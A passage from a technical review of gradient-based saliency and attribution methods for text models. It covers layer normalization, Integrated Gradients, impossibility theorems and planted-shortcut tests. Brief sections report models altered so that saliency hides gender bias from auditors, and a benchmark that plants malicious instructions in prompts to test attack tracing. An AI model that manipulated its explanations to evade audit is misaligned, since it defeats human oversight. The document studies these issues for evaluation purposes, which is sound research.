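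Integrated Gradients scores also depend on the choice of a straight-line path from the baseline to the input. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, with the input at (1, 3) and the baseline at (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives the first number a score of 1 and the second 0, because the first is smaller all along the line. Shapley values give each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They argued for the straight line as the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers have found counterexamples to the method's original uniqueness claims. It supplies four new sets of requirements, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients among a class of methods.

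Saturation can also occur along the line itself. For example, y might rise only in the first tenth of the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and have a gradient of (0.5, −0.5) for the rest. The two effects then cancel and the output stays flat, but this flat stretch adds 0.45 to the first word's score and subtracts 0.45 from the second's. The total is still correct. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examines how much such stretches affect the scores, and *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) treats them as a defect of the method.

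Integrated Gradients' theoretical advantage over gradient × input doesn't guarantee better results in practice. In Liu and colleagues' removal tests on six language models, Integrated Gradients with 20 points was clearly better in one of twelve comparisons and clearly worse in six.

### Scale invariance and layer normalization

Gradient × input has a separate problem in any model that ignores the length of an embedding. Let f be the output as a function of one token's embedding e, with the rest of the text fixed, and suppose that f(ce) = f(e) for every positive number c. The left side doesn't change as c changes, so its derivative with respect to c is zero. By the chain rule, that derivative at c = 1 is

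Σₖ gₖeₖ = 0

where gₖ is the derivative of the output with respect to eₖ. This is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, and it is zero however strongly the output depends on the embedding's direction.

For example, let f be the first number of a two-number embedding divided by the embedding's length. At (3, 4), the length is 5 and f is 0.6. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096), and its dot product with (3, 4) is 0.384 − 0.384, or zero. Yet changing the embedding to (4, 3) would raise f to 0.8.

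BERT meets the condition almost exactly. It sums the parts of each embedding and normalizes the result before the first layer. Because normalization divides by the standard deviation, doubling the length of the embedding gives almost the same result. The dot product of the gradient and the whole embedding is therefore practically zero for every token, for any text and any class being explained, so a ranking by this score reflects little except rounding error.

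Layer normalization also subtracts the mean, which has a further consequence. Adding the same constant to every number in the embedding also leaves the result unchanged, so the derivatives themselves must add up to zero. That defeats the sum and the mean of the gradient as reductions. The outcome depends on where the researcher takes the derivatives:

| Score | Whole embedding before normalization | Token part only, before normalization | Whole embedding after normalization |
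|---|---|---|---|
| Sum or mean of the gradient | zero | zero | usually not zero |
| Dot product of gradient and embedding | practically zero | usually not zero | usually not zero |
| L2 norm of the gradient | usually not zero | usually not zero | usually not zero |
| L2 norm of the product | usually not zero | usually not zero | usually not zero |

Abnar and Zuidema used the sum of the gradients as their reference for DistilBERT, which normalizes its embeddings. If they took the gradients with respect to the embeddings before normalization, their reference scores were rounding error, which could help explain why every method they tested had a correlation near zero.

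The token part can have a nonzero score because lengthening it, while the position and segment parts stay the same, changes the direction of the sum. In the two-number example, if (3, 4) is the sum of a token part (2, 1) and a position part (1, 3), their dot products with the gradient are 0.16 and −0.16. These scores must cancel, so the other parts of a word's embedding together get the opposite of the word's score.

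The L2 norm of the plain gradient is not zero, but it depends on the embedding's length, which the model does not use. Doubling the embedding in the example from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would halve the gradient without changing the output. Tokens with shorter embeddings therefore rank higher, other things being equal. Modarressi and colleagues' reference, the L2 norm of the gradient–embedding product, avoids this because the doubling and halving cancel. Its weakness is that it depends on the axes of the embedding space.

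Integrated Gradients can fail here as well. If the baseline replaces the whole embedding with zeros, every point on the line from the baseline to the input is a shortened copy of the same vector, and normalization restores each copy to the same length. The output therefore changes only very close to the baseline, and a sum over 20 or 300 points will almost certainly miss that change. Comparing the attributions' total with the difference in output between the input and the baseline would reveal the error. A baseline that changes only the token part of the embedding doesn't have this problem.

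Ferrando and colleagues note that current language models normalize before each block instead of after it, and that Llama 2 divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. In these models, the first attention block receives a normalized copy of each embedding, while the residual connection carries the original at its full length. The dot product is no longer zero, but lengthening the embedding doesn't change the normalized copy. The score therefore omits everything the first attention block received from the token.

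### Conservation in transformers

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, approached the same problem through conservation, the requirement that the scores of all the inputs add up to the output. They applied this requirement to each part of the network separately. Gradient × input meets it in a network of linear layers and ReLUs without bias terms, but a transformer has two other components that break it.

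One case is the attention head, which multiplies each vector by a weight that itself depends on the vectors. As a simple analogy, let the output be px, where the weight p equals x. At x = 3, the output is 9, but the gradient is 6 and gradient × input gives 18. The score counts the input twice, once as content and once for setting the weight. Ali and colleagues show that in a real head, the discrepancy depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the vectors. They expect this covariance to be non-zero because the scores are computed from those same vectors.

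The second is layer normalization. Implementations add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and Ali and colleagues derive how much of the total survives the step:

sum before normalization = ε / (ε + variance) × sum after normalization

With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, the fraction is about 0.001 per cent. The same zero dot product recurs at every normalization in the network, and in BERT it affects the sum of the scores over the whole text. Suppose that every embedding becomes one per cent longer after the first normalization, while the attention weights stay fixed and the layers add no constants. The vectors that reach the next normalization are then also one per cent longer, and it removes the change. The scores of all the tokens would add up to zero for any output, so any total in a real model comes only from shifts in attention and from added constants.

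Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the attention weights and the normalization's scaling factor as constants during the backward pass. In the analogy, fixing p at 3 gives a gradient of 3 and a score of 9, which equals the output. In code, this means adding a standard instruction, detach, in two places and then running ordinary gradient × input, which takes no longer than before.

The repair helped in tests on trained models. Ali and colleagues blanked out SST-2 sentences, restored the tokens in order of score, and tracked the probability of the correct class. The repair raised the area under that probability curve from 0.847 to 0.908. Repairing only normalization raised it to 0.907, and repairing only attention raised it to 0.855, so almost all of the gain came from repairing normalization.

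Adding up correctly is a weak requirement, though. For "dull" and "boring", the scores (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all add up to 1. Freezing attention also ignores any influence a word has by directing attention elsewhere, as does Jain and Wallace's cut at the attention module. The repaired and ordinary versions of gradient × input are different reference scores, and a candidate method that holds attention fixed, such as GlobEnc, may agree better with the repaired version because both hold attention fixed.

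### Logits with a common term

Conservation concerns the path from the output back to the tokens, but the output itself can also make gradients misleading. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But it changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of the added function.

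Suppose a classifier represents two words by the numbers a and b, and its logits are 3a for "positive" and a for "negative". The gradients of the "positive" logit are 3 for the first word and 0 for the second. Adding 10b to both logits leaves the gap between them at 2a, so the classifier makes the same predictions with the same confidence on every text. But the gradients of the "positive" logit are now 3 and 10, so the second word ranks first even though it has no effect on any probability. The added function can be anything, so someone could use it to produce almost any saliency ranking. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier, where the alteration strongly distorted heatmaps based on logits but left those based on probabilities unchanged.

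An ordinary classifier's logits may contain a common term of any size, even if no one has tampered with the model, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and so doesn't determine that term. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients nevertheless tend to look sensible. They hypothesize that a logit also acts as a rough estimate of how typical an input is of its class. In their experiments with image classifiers, gradient explanations improved when training strengthened this link and got worse when training weakened it. If they are right, a logit's gradient partly describes what members of the class look like, which is different from what led the model to choose that class.

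Researchers can remove the common term by differentiating the probability, its logarithm or the difference between two logits. The same applies to the next-token logits of a text generator. Some functions of the probabilities are unsuitable outputs, however. Liu and colleagues met this problem with their Fisher Scope, which concerns changes in all the next-token probabilities together. The natural measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so it reaches its minimum at the actual input, where its gradient is zero for every token. Liu and colleagues therefore had to use second-order information.

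### Shifted inputs

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) compared two networks. The second received the same inputs as the first with a constant vector m added, and its first-layer biases were adjusted to cancel the effect of m. The two networks therefore compute the same outputs for corresponding inputs, and their gradients are identical. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should give the same explanation for both networks, a requirement they call input invariance.

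Adding a constant to the inputs can change how gradient × input ranks them, even when the model is adjusted to give the same output. For y = 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 3), the products are 2 and 3, so the second input ranks first. Adding 4 to both inputs gives (5, 7), and y = 2x₁ + x₂ − 12 produces the same output of 5. The products are now 10 and 7, so the first input ranks first.

Kindermans and colleagues showed the effect with two networks that classify handwritten digits, one using pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The plain gradient gave identical heatmaps for both, but gradient × input did not. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros also gave different heatmaps. With a black image as the baseline, its heatmaps matched because black shifted with the other pixel values, but they differed again when the shift was a checkerboard pattern.

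It is debatable whether gradient × input is wrong here. It measures each input's contribution relative to zero, and the shift changes which input counts as zero. But the position of zero is often an arbitrary result of how someone encoded the data.

In BERT, the way an embedding is divided into parts is arbitrary. Adding a vector m to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position embedding leaves all the sums, outputs and gradients unchanged. But it changes the dot product of each token part with its gradient g by g · m, which differs from token to token. Using only the token part therefore avoids the zero dot product caused by normalization, but makes the result depend on an arbitrary zero point. Integrated Gradients has the same weakness if the baseline for the token part is all zeros, but not if it is the embedding of a real token, such as padding, because m then cancels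 in the difference between the token embedding and the baseline.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Completeness is the main advantage of Integrated Gradients over the plain gradient. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for some questions it is a liability. Their main theorem applies under four conditions:

- The method is complete and linear, where linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP qualify.
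- The question is how the output behaves when one feature moves within a fixed distance of its actual value, for example whether the output rises or falls, or whether it changes at all.
- The baseline includes values outside that distance.
- The user knows only the attribution, and the model could be any member of a rich class of functions, such as neural networks of moderate size.

Under these conditions, no rule for interpreting the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing. A rule that correctly classifies every rising function at least 80 per cent of the time will also misclassify some falling function as rising at least 80 per cent of the time.

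A complete attribution method can give the same score to functions with different gradients at the input. For a single input x = 1 and a baseline of 0, the score must be f(1) − f(0). This is 1 for both f(x) = x and f(x) = 4x − 3x², but their slopes at the input are 1 and −2. The score depends only on the function's values at the input and the baseline, so it doesn't show how the function responds to small changes near the input.

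The theorem does not cover the plain gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether the output responds to a feature, provided the changes are small enough. The theorem also does not apply to measuring the effect of moving a feature all the way to the baseline. With a single input, a complete method gives that effect exactly, but with several inputs it may not. For example, Integrated Gradients gives "dull" and "boring" 0.5 each, although deleting either alone has no effect.

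The guarantee that fails would have to hold for every model in the class, but trained models might be easier to explain than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but no text datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images.

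The theorem is about what users can infer from attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, but some later papers overstate it. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", but Integrated Gradients has both.

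Caraker and colleagues' own theorem, which they checked by computer, is about retraining. If two features are strongly correlated, equally good models may rely on either one. Suppose "dull" and "boring" nearly always appear together, and one training run produces a classifier that depends mostly on "dull" while another produces one that depends mostly on "boring". No ranking method can be faithful to both classifiers, give the same order for both and avoid declaring a tie. The theorem covers a feature's overall importance in a model, not its importance in a single text, but it implies that an unstable ranking is not necessarily the attribution method's fault.

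Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show how close the alternatives to gradient × input remain to it. They consider any method that is complete and linear and gives a score of zero to features that never affect the output. For a smooth model, the scores of every such method equal

gradient × (input − baseline) + remainder

For methods that respond smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder is at most a quantity proportional to the model's maximum curvature. A high correlation between Integrated Gradients and gradient × input may therefore mean only that the model is nearly linear between the baseline and the input. The bound also grows with the number of input dimensions. An input of twenty BERT tokens has 15,360 dimensions, so the bound may be too loose to be informative for text.

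Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model on many altered inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model's output responds to small changes in ten features, with no false alarms and over 90 per cent of real responses detected. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the approach is infeasible for small changes to a 768-number embedding. But a single token has a finite number of replacements, and trying all of them in BERT's vocabulary takes about 30,000 runs.

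## Testing saliency on planted evidence and altered models

A fault that is easy to produce in a small formula may rarely matter in a trained model, so researchers have tested saliency in settings where they know part of the right answer. They plant the evidence themselves, use sentences in which grammar determines the answer, or alter a model in a way that should or should not change its explanations.

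### A comparison that favoured gradients

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared six attribution methods and found gradient methods the best overall. They trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network, which scans a text through short windows, on three tasks: entailment between sentences, the sentiment of film reviews and the sentiment of tweets. Each method then took five tests:

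- human agreement, or how well the top-scoring words match those that annotators marked;
- confidence, or how accurately a simple model can predict the classifier's confidence from the scores;
- masking, or how fast the classifier's performance falls as the top-ranked words disappear;
- consistency between models, or whether two networks whose internal activations on a text are similar also get similar scores;
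- consistency between texts, which makes the same comparison for two texts in one network.

The table gives the average over the five tests for BERT, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Occlusion is a form of leave-one-out that replaces a token's embedding with zeros.

| Method | Entailment | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
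| Gradient × input, mean | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| LIME | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Occlusion | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Random scores | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

A gradient method came first or second in all nine combinations of model and task. This supports Modarressi and colleagues' choice of the L2 norm of the gradient–embedding product as a reference, but not the signed dot product, which ranks tokens in the same order as the product's mean.

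However, the averages are hard to interpret as measures of faithfulness. Human agreement measures plausibility, and the two consistency tests are valid only if similar activations mean similar reasoning. On the film reviews, random scores beat occlusion, sampled Shapley values and the mean of gradient × input, and the gradient norms did no better than a random order in the masking test. None of the five tests checks a method against words the classifier is known to have used.

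### Planted words

Bastings and colleagues arranged such a comparison by giving BERT and an LSTM an easy rule to learn. They took real texts, inserted artificial words at random positions and set the label according to one of three rules:

- single word: "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1;
- word in context: "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third artificial word is also present;
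- ordered pair: "#0" before "#1" means label 0, and the reverse order means label 1.

They added these texts to three ordinary datasets, two of film reviews and one of toxic comments, making each 20 per cent larger. For the two-word rules, they also put one of the artificial words into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the word alone did not indicate the label.

Two checks confirmed that the models relied on the planted words. On new texts that all contained a shortcut, the models were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time. Models trained only on the original data scored 50 per cent on the same texts, so no other words could have revealed the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.6 percentage points or less.

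Precision is the share of planted words that a method puts at the top of its ranking, counting one place for the single-word rule and two for the others. Averaging the published figures over the three datasets gives:

| Model and method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT, gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| BERT, gradient × input, dot product | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
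| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| LSTM, gradient, L2 norm | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM, gradient, mean | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| LSTM, gradient × input, dot product | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The figures for Integrated Gradients explain the logit and use a placeholder token as the baseline. Those for LIME use 3,000 altered texts.

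The plain gradient norm is almost perfect on BERT but finds only about half of the planted words in the LSTM's two-word rules. A precision of 0.5 there can mean that the norm finds one word of each pair and misses the other. For the word-in-context rule on toxic comments, a reader would have to go down the ranking to the 26th word on average to see both. The dot product does well on the LSTM and badly on BERT.

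Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradients are less noisy in BERT because of its residual connections. That could explain the norm's advantage on BERT but not the dot product's failure there, which layer normalization could explain. If the gradients are those of the whole embedding before normalization, the dot product is practically zero for every token, and so is the mean. The LSTM has no layer normalization after its embeddings. Two results fit this explanation. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline had exactly the same precision as the dot product on all nine BERT datasets, whether it used 100 points or 1,000. And on the toxic comments, the mean of the logit's gradient ranked the single planted word first 41 per cent of the time, yet the word's average rank was 48, so in the other comments it must have come about 81st on average. Rounding error could produce such extremes,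 because it tends to be largest where the gradient is largest but can have either sign.

Atanasova and colleagues, by contrast, found the mean of BERT's plain gradient nearly as good as the norm. The two results would be compatible if their software took absolute values before averaging, because that ranks tokens in the same order as the L1 norm.

These results support some of the reference scores used in earlier studies more than others. Jain and Wallace used an absolute dot product with a BiLSTM, and the dot product was among the better choices for the LSTM here. Meister and colleagues used the plain gradient norm with BiLSTMs, and that pairing did poorly. Abnar and Zuidema used the sum of the gradient with DistilBERT. The sum ranks tokens in the same order as the mean, which did poorly on BERT. The tests did not include the reference used by Modarressi and colleagues.

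Even perfect precision leaves most of a ranking untested. If saliency ranks the decisive word first but orders the others at random, a developer can still use it to find that word, but a correlation over all the tokens would compare other attribution methods mostly with noise.

Planted words also differ from natural evidence. Each one is new to the model, has no other meaning and completely determines the label, whereas the label of a real review depends on many words. Planted words are never redundant, so the experiment can't reveal the error in gradients when "dull" and "boring" are each enough for a negative label. High precision therefore shows that saliency can find a simple, decisive clue in that type of model. Low precision is more informative, because a method that misses such a clue is unlikely to do better when the evidence is subtle. Bastings and colleagues found that success with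 a single word did not extend to pairs.

### Weaker clues and generative models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, considered earlier planted shortcuts extreme and built a milder one. They put one actor's name in positive film reviews and another's in negative ones, in about 0.3 per cent of the training data, and trained GPT-2, an early text generator, to classify the reviews. They then measured each name's effect by swapping it into new reviews. The "negative" name lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84 to 54 per cent, and the "positive" name lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70 to 33 per cent. When 1 per cent of the training reviews contained a shortcut, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name.

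This design is closer to the natural case because the name competes with the rest of the review. It also makes the correct attribution less certain, because the name's average effect doesn't determine how the words in a particular review should be ranked. More than half of the positive reviews kept their label despite the "negative" actor, so a method that ranks the name below other words in one of those reviews isn't necessarily wrong.

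For larger generative models, the clue can be a whole example in the prompt. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave models a list of examples, all but one of which fitted two rules. In one task, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule could be to add two letters or to double the number. A single example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is addition. A model that uses this example will turn "i" into "iii" rather than "ii".

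They fine-tuned six models from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to solve the tasks, and analysed only correct answers. For the gradient norm, they took the gradient of the difference between the probability of the right answer and that of the answer under the other rule, computed its L1 norm for each token, and added up the norms within each example. The decisive example should then have the highest total, or at least the second highest, because a model has to compare it with another example to identify the rule.

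The gradient norm often beat Integrated Gradients and attention weights, but no method worked reliably across tasks and models, and gradient methods generally did worse on larger models. Some attribution methods frequently failed even when the model only had to look up a value given earlier in the prompt. Erasing each example in turn generally worked best. Ye and colleagues say this is unsurprising, because the question has no definite answer without the decisive example.

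These results weaken the case for expecting saliency to work on current generators because it worked on BERT, but saliency may not be at fault. The experiment establishes which example a model needs to infer the rule. However, training on a task could teach the model other habits, such as preferring one rule, that make it rely less on that example, in which case a low score for the example might be correct.

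*TracLLM* (2025) plants passages instead of examples, inserting malicious instructions or false information into long prompts. It measures precision and recall in tracing an output back to these passages, and one of its baselines is the gradient of the output's probability. This is a realistic test for tracing attacks, where a user needs to find the right passage. Unlike a rank correlation over tokens, it doesn't measure how a method ranks the words within a passage.

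### Grammatical cues in language models

Researchers can also use evidence that grammar already provides, instead of planting it. In "the consultant that loves the parents", the next verb should be singular to agree with "consultant", and "parents" is a distraction. Ding and Koehn used such sentences to test saliency on an LSTM, a QRNN (another recurrent network), and a transformer, all language models. They replaced each model's output layer with one that predicts only whether the next verb is singular or plural, or whether the next pronoun is masculine or feminine. Without this change, a noun could score highly because it makes a particular verb likely, as "polling station" does with "vote".

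A method passes if it scores at least one noun that matches the model's prediction higher than every noun that conflicts with it. This applies even when the prediction is wrong, so if the model chooses the plural in the example, "parents" should score higher. The table shows the share of sentences on which each method passed. SmoothGrad used 30 noisy copies of each input, and all three methods used the dot product to get a single score for each token.

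| Model and method | Number, news text | Number, templates | Gender, documents | Gender, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary gradient | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Transformer, ordinary gradient | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
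| Transformer, Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Random scores would pass about half the time, so ordinary saliency did worse than chance on the LSTM in every dataset. It was the weakest of the three methods in every other case except the QRNN on documents, where SmoothGrad scored lower. Averaging over noisy copies removed most of the failures in the other two models. We would expect this if the gradient at a single point varies erratically but the broader slope is informative.

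Ding and Koehn also trained a 4-layer transformer to imitate their 16-layer one and correlated the two models' saliency scores. The average Pearson correlation was between 0.10 and 0.29 for ordinary saliency and between 0.57 and 0.69 for SmoothGrad. The smaller model might reach its answers differently, which would lower both sets of correlations. But the two models' SmoothGrad scores were still considerably similar, so much of the instability in the ordinary scores probably comes from the saliency method rather than from differences between the models.

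This test is less strict than it seems because it covers only the relevant nouns. Grammar determines which noun should matter, but a model can reach the right answer using a different one. In one sentence, the smaller transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three methods gave the highest score to a singular noun that was not the subject. All three methods may have been wrong, or the model may have relied on the wrong noun. Ding and Koehn therefore classify it as a test of plausibility.

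*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) uses grammatical cues alongside two other evaluations, and it criticises using gradients as a reference for judging faithfulness. Its method, Value Zeroing, is applied to each layer separately, and rollout then combines the results across layers. In each attention head, a token has a value vector, the content that other positions receive in proportion to their attention weights. Value Zeroing sets one token's value vectors to zero, leaves the attention weights unchanged, computes the rest of the layer and measures how much the output at another position changes direction. Unlike GlobEnc, the method includes the feed-forward network.

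The test uses sentences such as "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", where BERT has to choose between "do" and "does". The cue is "pictures". BERT chose correctly 96 per cent of the time before further training on such sentences and 99 per cent afterwards.

The first evaluation measured how much of each method's score went to the cue in each layer. Value Zeroing gave the cue more weight than the other methods of tracing information between tokens, while gradient methods highlighted it only in the early layers. The second evaluation used a separate classifier to predict "singular" or "plural" from the vector at the masked position. The classifier performed better in later layers. Across layers, its performance had a Spearman correlation of about 0.65 with the weight Value Zeroing gave the cue, and of −0.96 or lower with the weight gradient × input gave the cue.

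That negative correlation is weak evidence against saliency. By the upper layers, the information from "pictures" has already reached the masked position. Changing the vector at "pictures" can then have little effect on the answer, so its gradient should be small. A correct measure of influence on the output would decline through the layers while the classifier's success rose, and two steady trends in opposite directions give a correlation near −1. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* concludes that gradients are unreliable for analysing individual layers. This conclusion does not apply to saliency as a reference score, which uses only the input embeddings.

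The third evaluation does concern the input, correlating each method's scores with the drop in the correct answer's probability when a placeholder replaces a token. Value Zeroing did best, but its Spearman correlations were only 0.26 before the further training and 0.31 after it. GlobEnc, whose scores agreed well with gradient × input in sentiment classification, had correlations of −0.01 and −0.09. This evaluation again judges methods by their agreement with another method, here leave-one-out instead of saliency. Value Zeroing may have agreed with it better partly because both remove content.

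*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attributions help another model. The researchers computed scores linking each source word to each target word and inserted them into the attention mechanism of a smaller model as it learned to translate. Attention, Value Zeroing and a gradient score from inside the network improved the translations most. Saliency, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients gave smaller and less consistent improvements. But scores that already resemble attention have an advantage when a model must use them as attention. The scores that helped most were also those that a transformer could most easily learn to reproduce. The ranking therefore measures how useful the scores are as attention, and saliency could be faithful without being useful in that way.

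### Randomizing the model

Another kind of test needs no decisive word or annotation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that an explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer downwards or in one layer at a time. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

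The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the backward pass, hardly changed when the weights were random. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained model. They looked convincing because people expect an explanation to follow the outline of the object.

The signed gradient × input scores lost their rank correlation with the original scores almost as soon as randomization began, but the absolute scores stayed correlated and the outline of a bird remained visible. The input causes this, because a pixel of zero gives a product of zero whatever the gradient, so a black background stays blank in any network. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) likewise found a handwritten 3 still visible in the gradient × input heatmap of a network fitted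 to random labels, and proposed a modified score that removes it.

Something similar could happen with text. If the gradient's entries were random numbers of similar size for every token, the L2 norm of the gradient–embedding product would be roughly proportional to the length of the embedding. The ranking would then depend on the lengths of the words' embeddings rather than on what the model does with the words. A candidate method that also favours long embeddings would correlate with this reference for that reason.

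*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the test results depend on the images. When a picture contains a single object, heatmaps for a trained and a random network may both cover it. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) extended the tests to text. On images, it found that every method that leaves the backward pass unmodified responds to randomization, and that the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients falls close to zero once the last layer is random.

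Results from Atanasova and colleagues amount to another text version of the altered-model test. They reported agreement with human annotators for each trained network and for an untrained network with random weights. They measured agreement by mean average precision, which is 1 if the words the annotators marked fill the top of the ranking. On the entailment task, random scores reach 0.30.

| Model | Gradient norm, trained | Gradient norm, untrained | Norm of gradient × input, trained | Norm of gradient × input, untrained |
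|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Convolutional network | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| LSTM | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

BERT's agreement with annotators depends entirely on training, but about half of the LSTM's advantage over random scores is present before training. On film reviews, the LSTM's gradient norm scored 0.108 with training and 0.106 without, compared with 0.079 for random scores, though this LSTM was also a poor classifier. Word position is one possible cause. A recurrent network's gradients depend on how far a word is from the end, even with random weights, and the words that annotators mark may tend to occur in certain places. The same effect could produce part of the correlation between saliency and another method, and correlating the two methods on an untrained copy of the model would give a baseline for that part.

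Passing a randomization test is only weak evidence that a method ranks words correctly. A method that reversed saliency's ranking, putting the least important word first, would change just as much when the model's weights were randomized. The tests can expose a reference score that reflects the input or the architecture more than the trained model, but they can't measure how closely a score that passes matches each word's true importance to the model.

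### Different gradients, nearly identical predictions

The opposite alteration keeps a model's behaviour and changes its gradients. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues did this to BERT in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020). Their altered models gave the same predictions as the originals on 99 per cent of sentiment examples and 98 per cent of entailment examples, with almost the same accuracy, but saliency now highlighted irrelevant words. The score was the absolute dot product, as in Jain and Wallace's experiments. The target was the first word of the text in one set of models and stop words such as "the" and "of" in another. The table shows how often a target word had the highest score.

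| Task and target | Saliency, original | Saliency, altered | Integrated Gradients, original | Integrated Gradients, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, first word | 8% | 99.5% | 2% | 3% |
| Sentiment, stop words | 14% | 97% | 10% | 10% |
| Entailment, first word | 1% | 98% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Entailment, stop words | 5% | 79% | 4% | 4% |
| Question answering, first word | 0.5% | 49% | 6% | 6% |

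SmoothGrad failed almost as badly as ordinary saliency, so the gradients are misleading around the input as well as at it. Integrated Gradients, which also uses points far from the input, mostly kept its original rankings. But under a stronger version of the alteration, it ranked the first word highest in 48 per cent of the sentiment examples. Taking gradients of probabilities instead of logits would not solve the problem, because Wang and colleagues differentiated the loss, which already depends only on the probabilities.

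They also applied the alteration to a classifier that relied heavily on gender to decide whether a biography described a surgeon or a physician. Before the change, pronouns such as "he" and "her" received 15 per cent more saliency than the average token. Afterwards they received 56 per cent less, although the predictions were almost the same. An auditor using saliency would therefore have seen less evidence of bias, even though the bias had not decreased.

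A method's correlation with gradient saliency can therefore collapse even when the method is not at fault. Leave-one-out runs the model on altered texts and uses only its outputs. If the two models' probabilities are also close on those texts, leave-one-out will produce nearly the same scores for both, but its correlation with saliency could be high for the original model and low for the altered one.

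The altered models' gradients accurately described how sensitive the output was to tiny changes in the embeddings of stop words, but this sensitivity had little to do with the words' effect on the prediction. Replacing one word with another is never a tiny change in the embedding. When Wang and colleagues replaced the words with the largest gradients, the altered models needed more replacements than the originals before their predictions changed.

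The experiment is a deliberately constructed worst case, and it does not show how often ordinary training leads to such a mismatch. It does show that saliency's accuracy can't be inferred from a model's predictions or test scores, since two models can be nearly identical on those measures and have entirely different gradients.

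## Removal tests as an alternative standard

Critics of evaluating attribution methods by their agreement with each other usually recommend removal tests instead. These tests measure how much a model's predictions change when a method's top-ranked tokens are removed, so they need no second attribution method. Most of the evidence for DecompX came from such tests. Removal tests don't require saliency to be correct, but they depend on other assumptions.

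### From a ranking to a score

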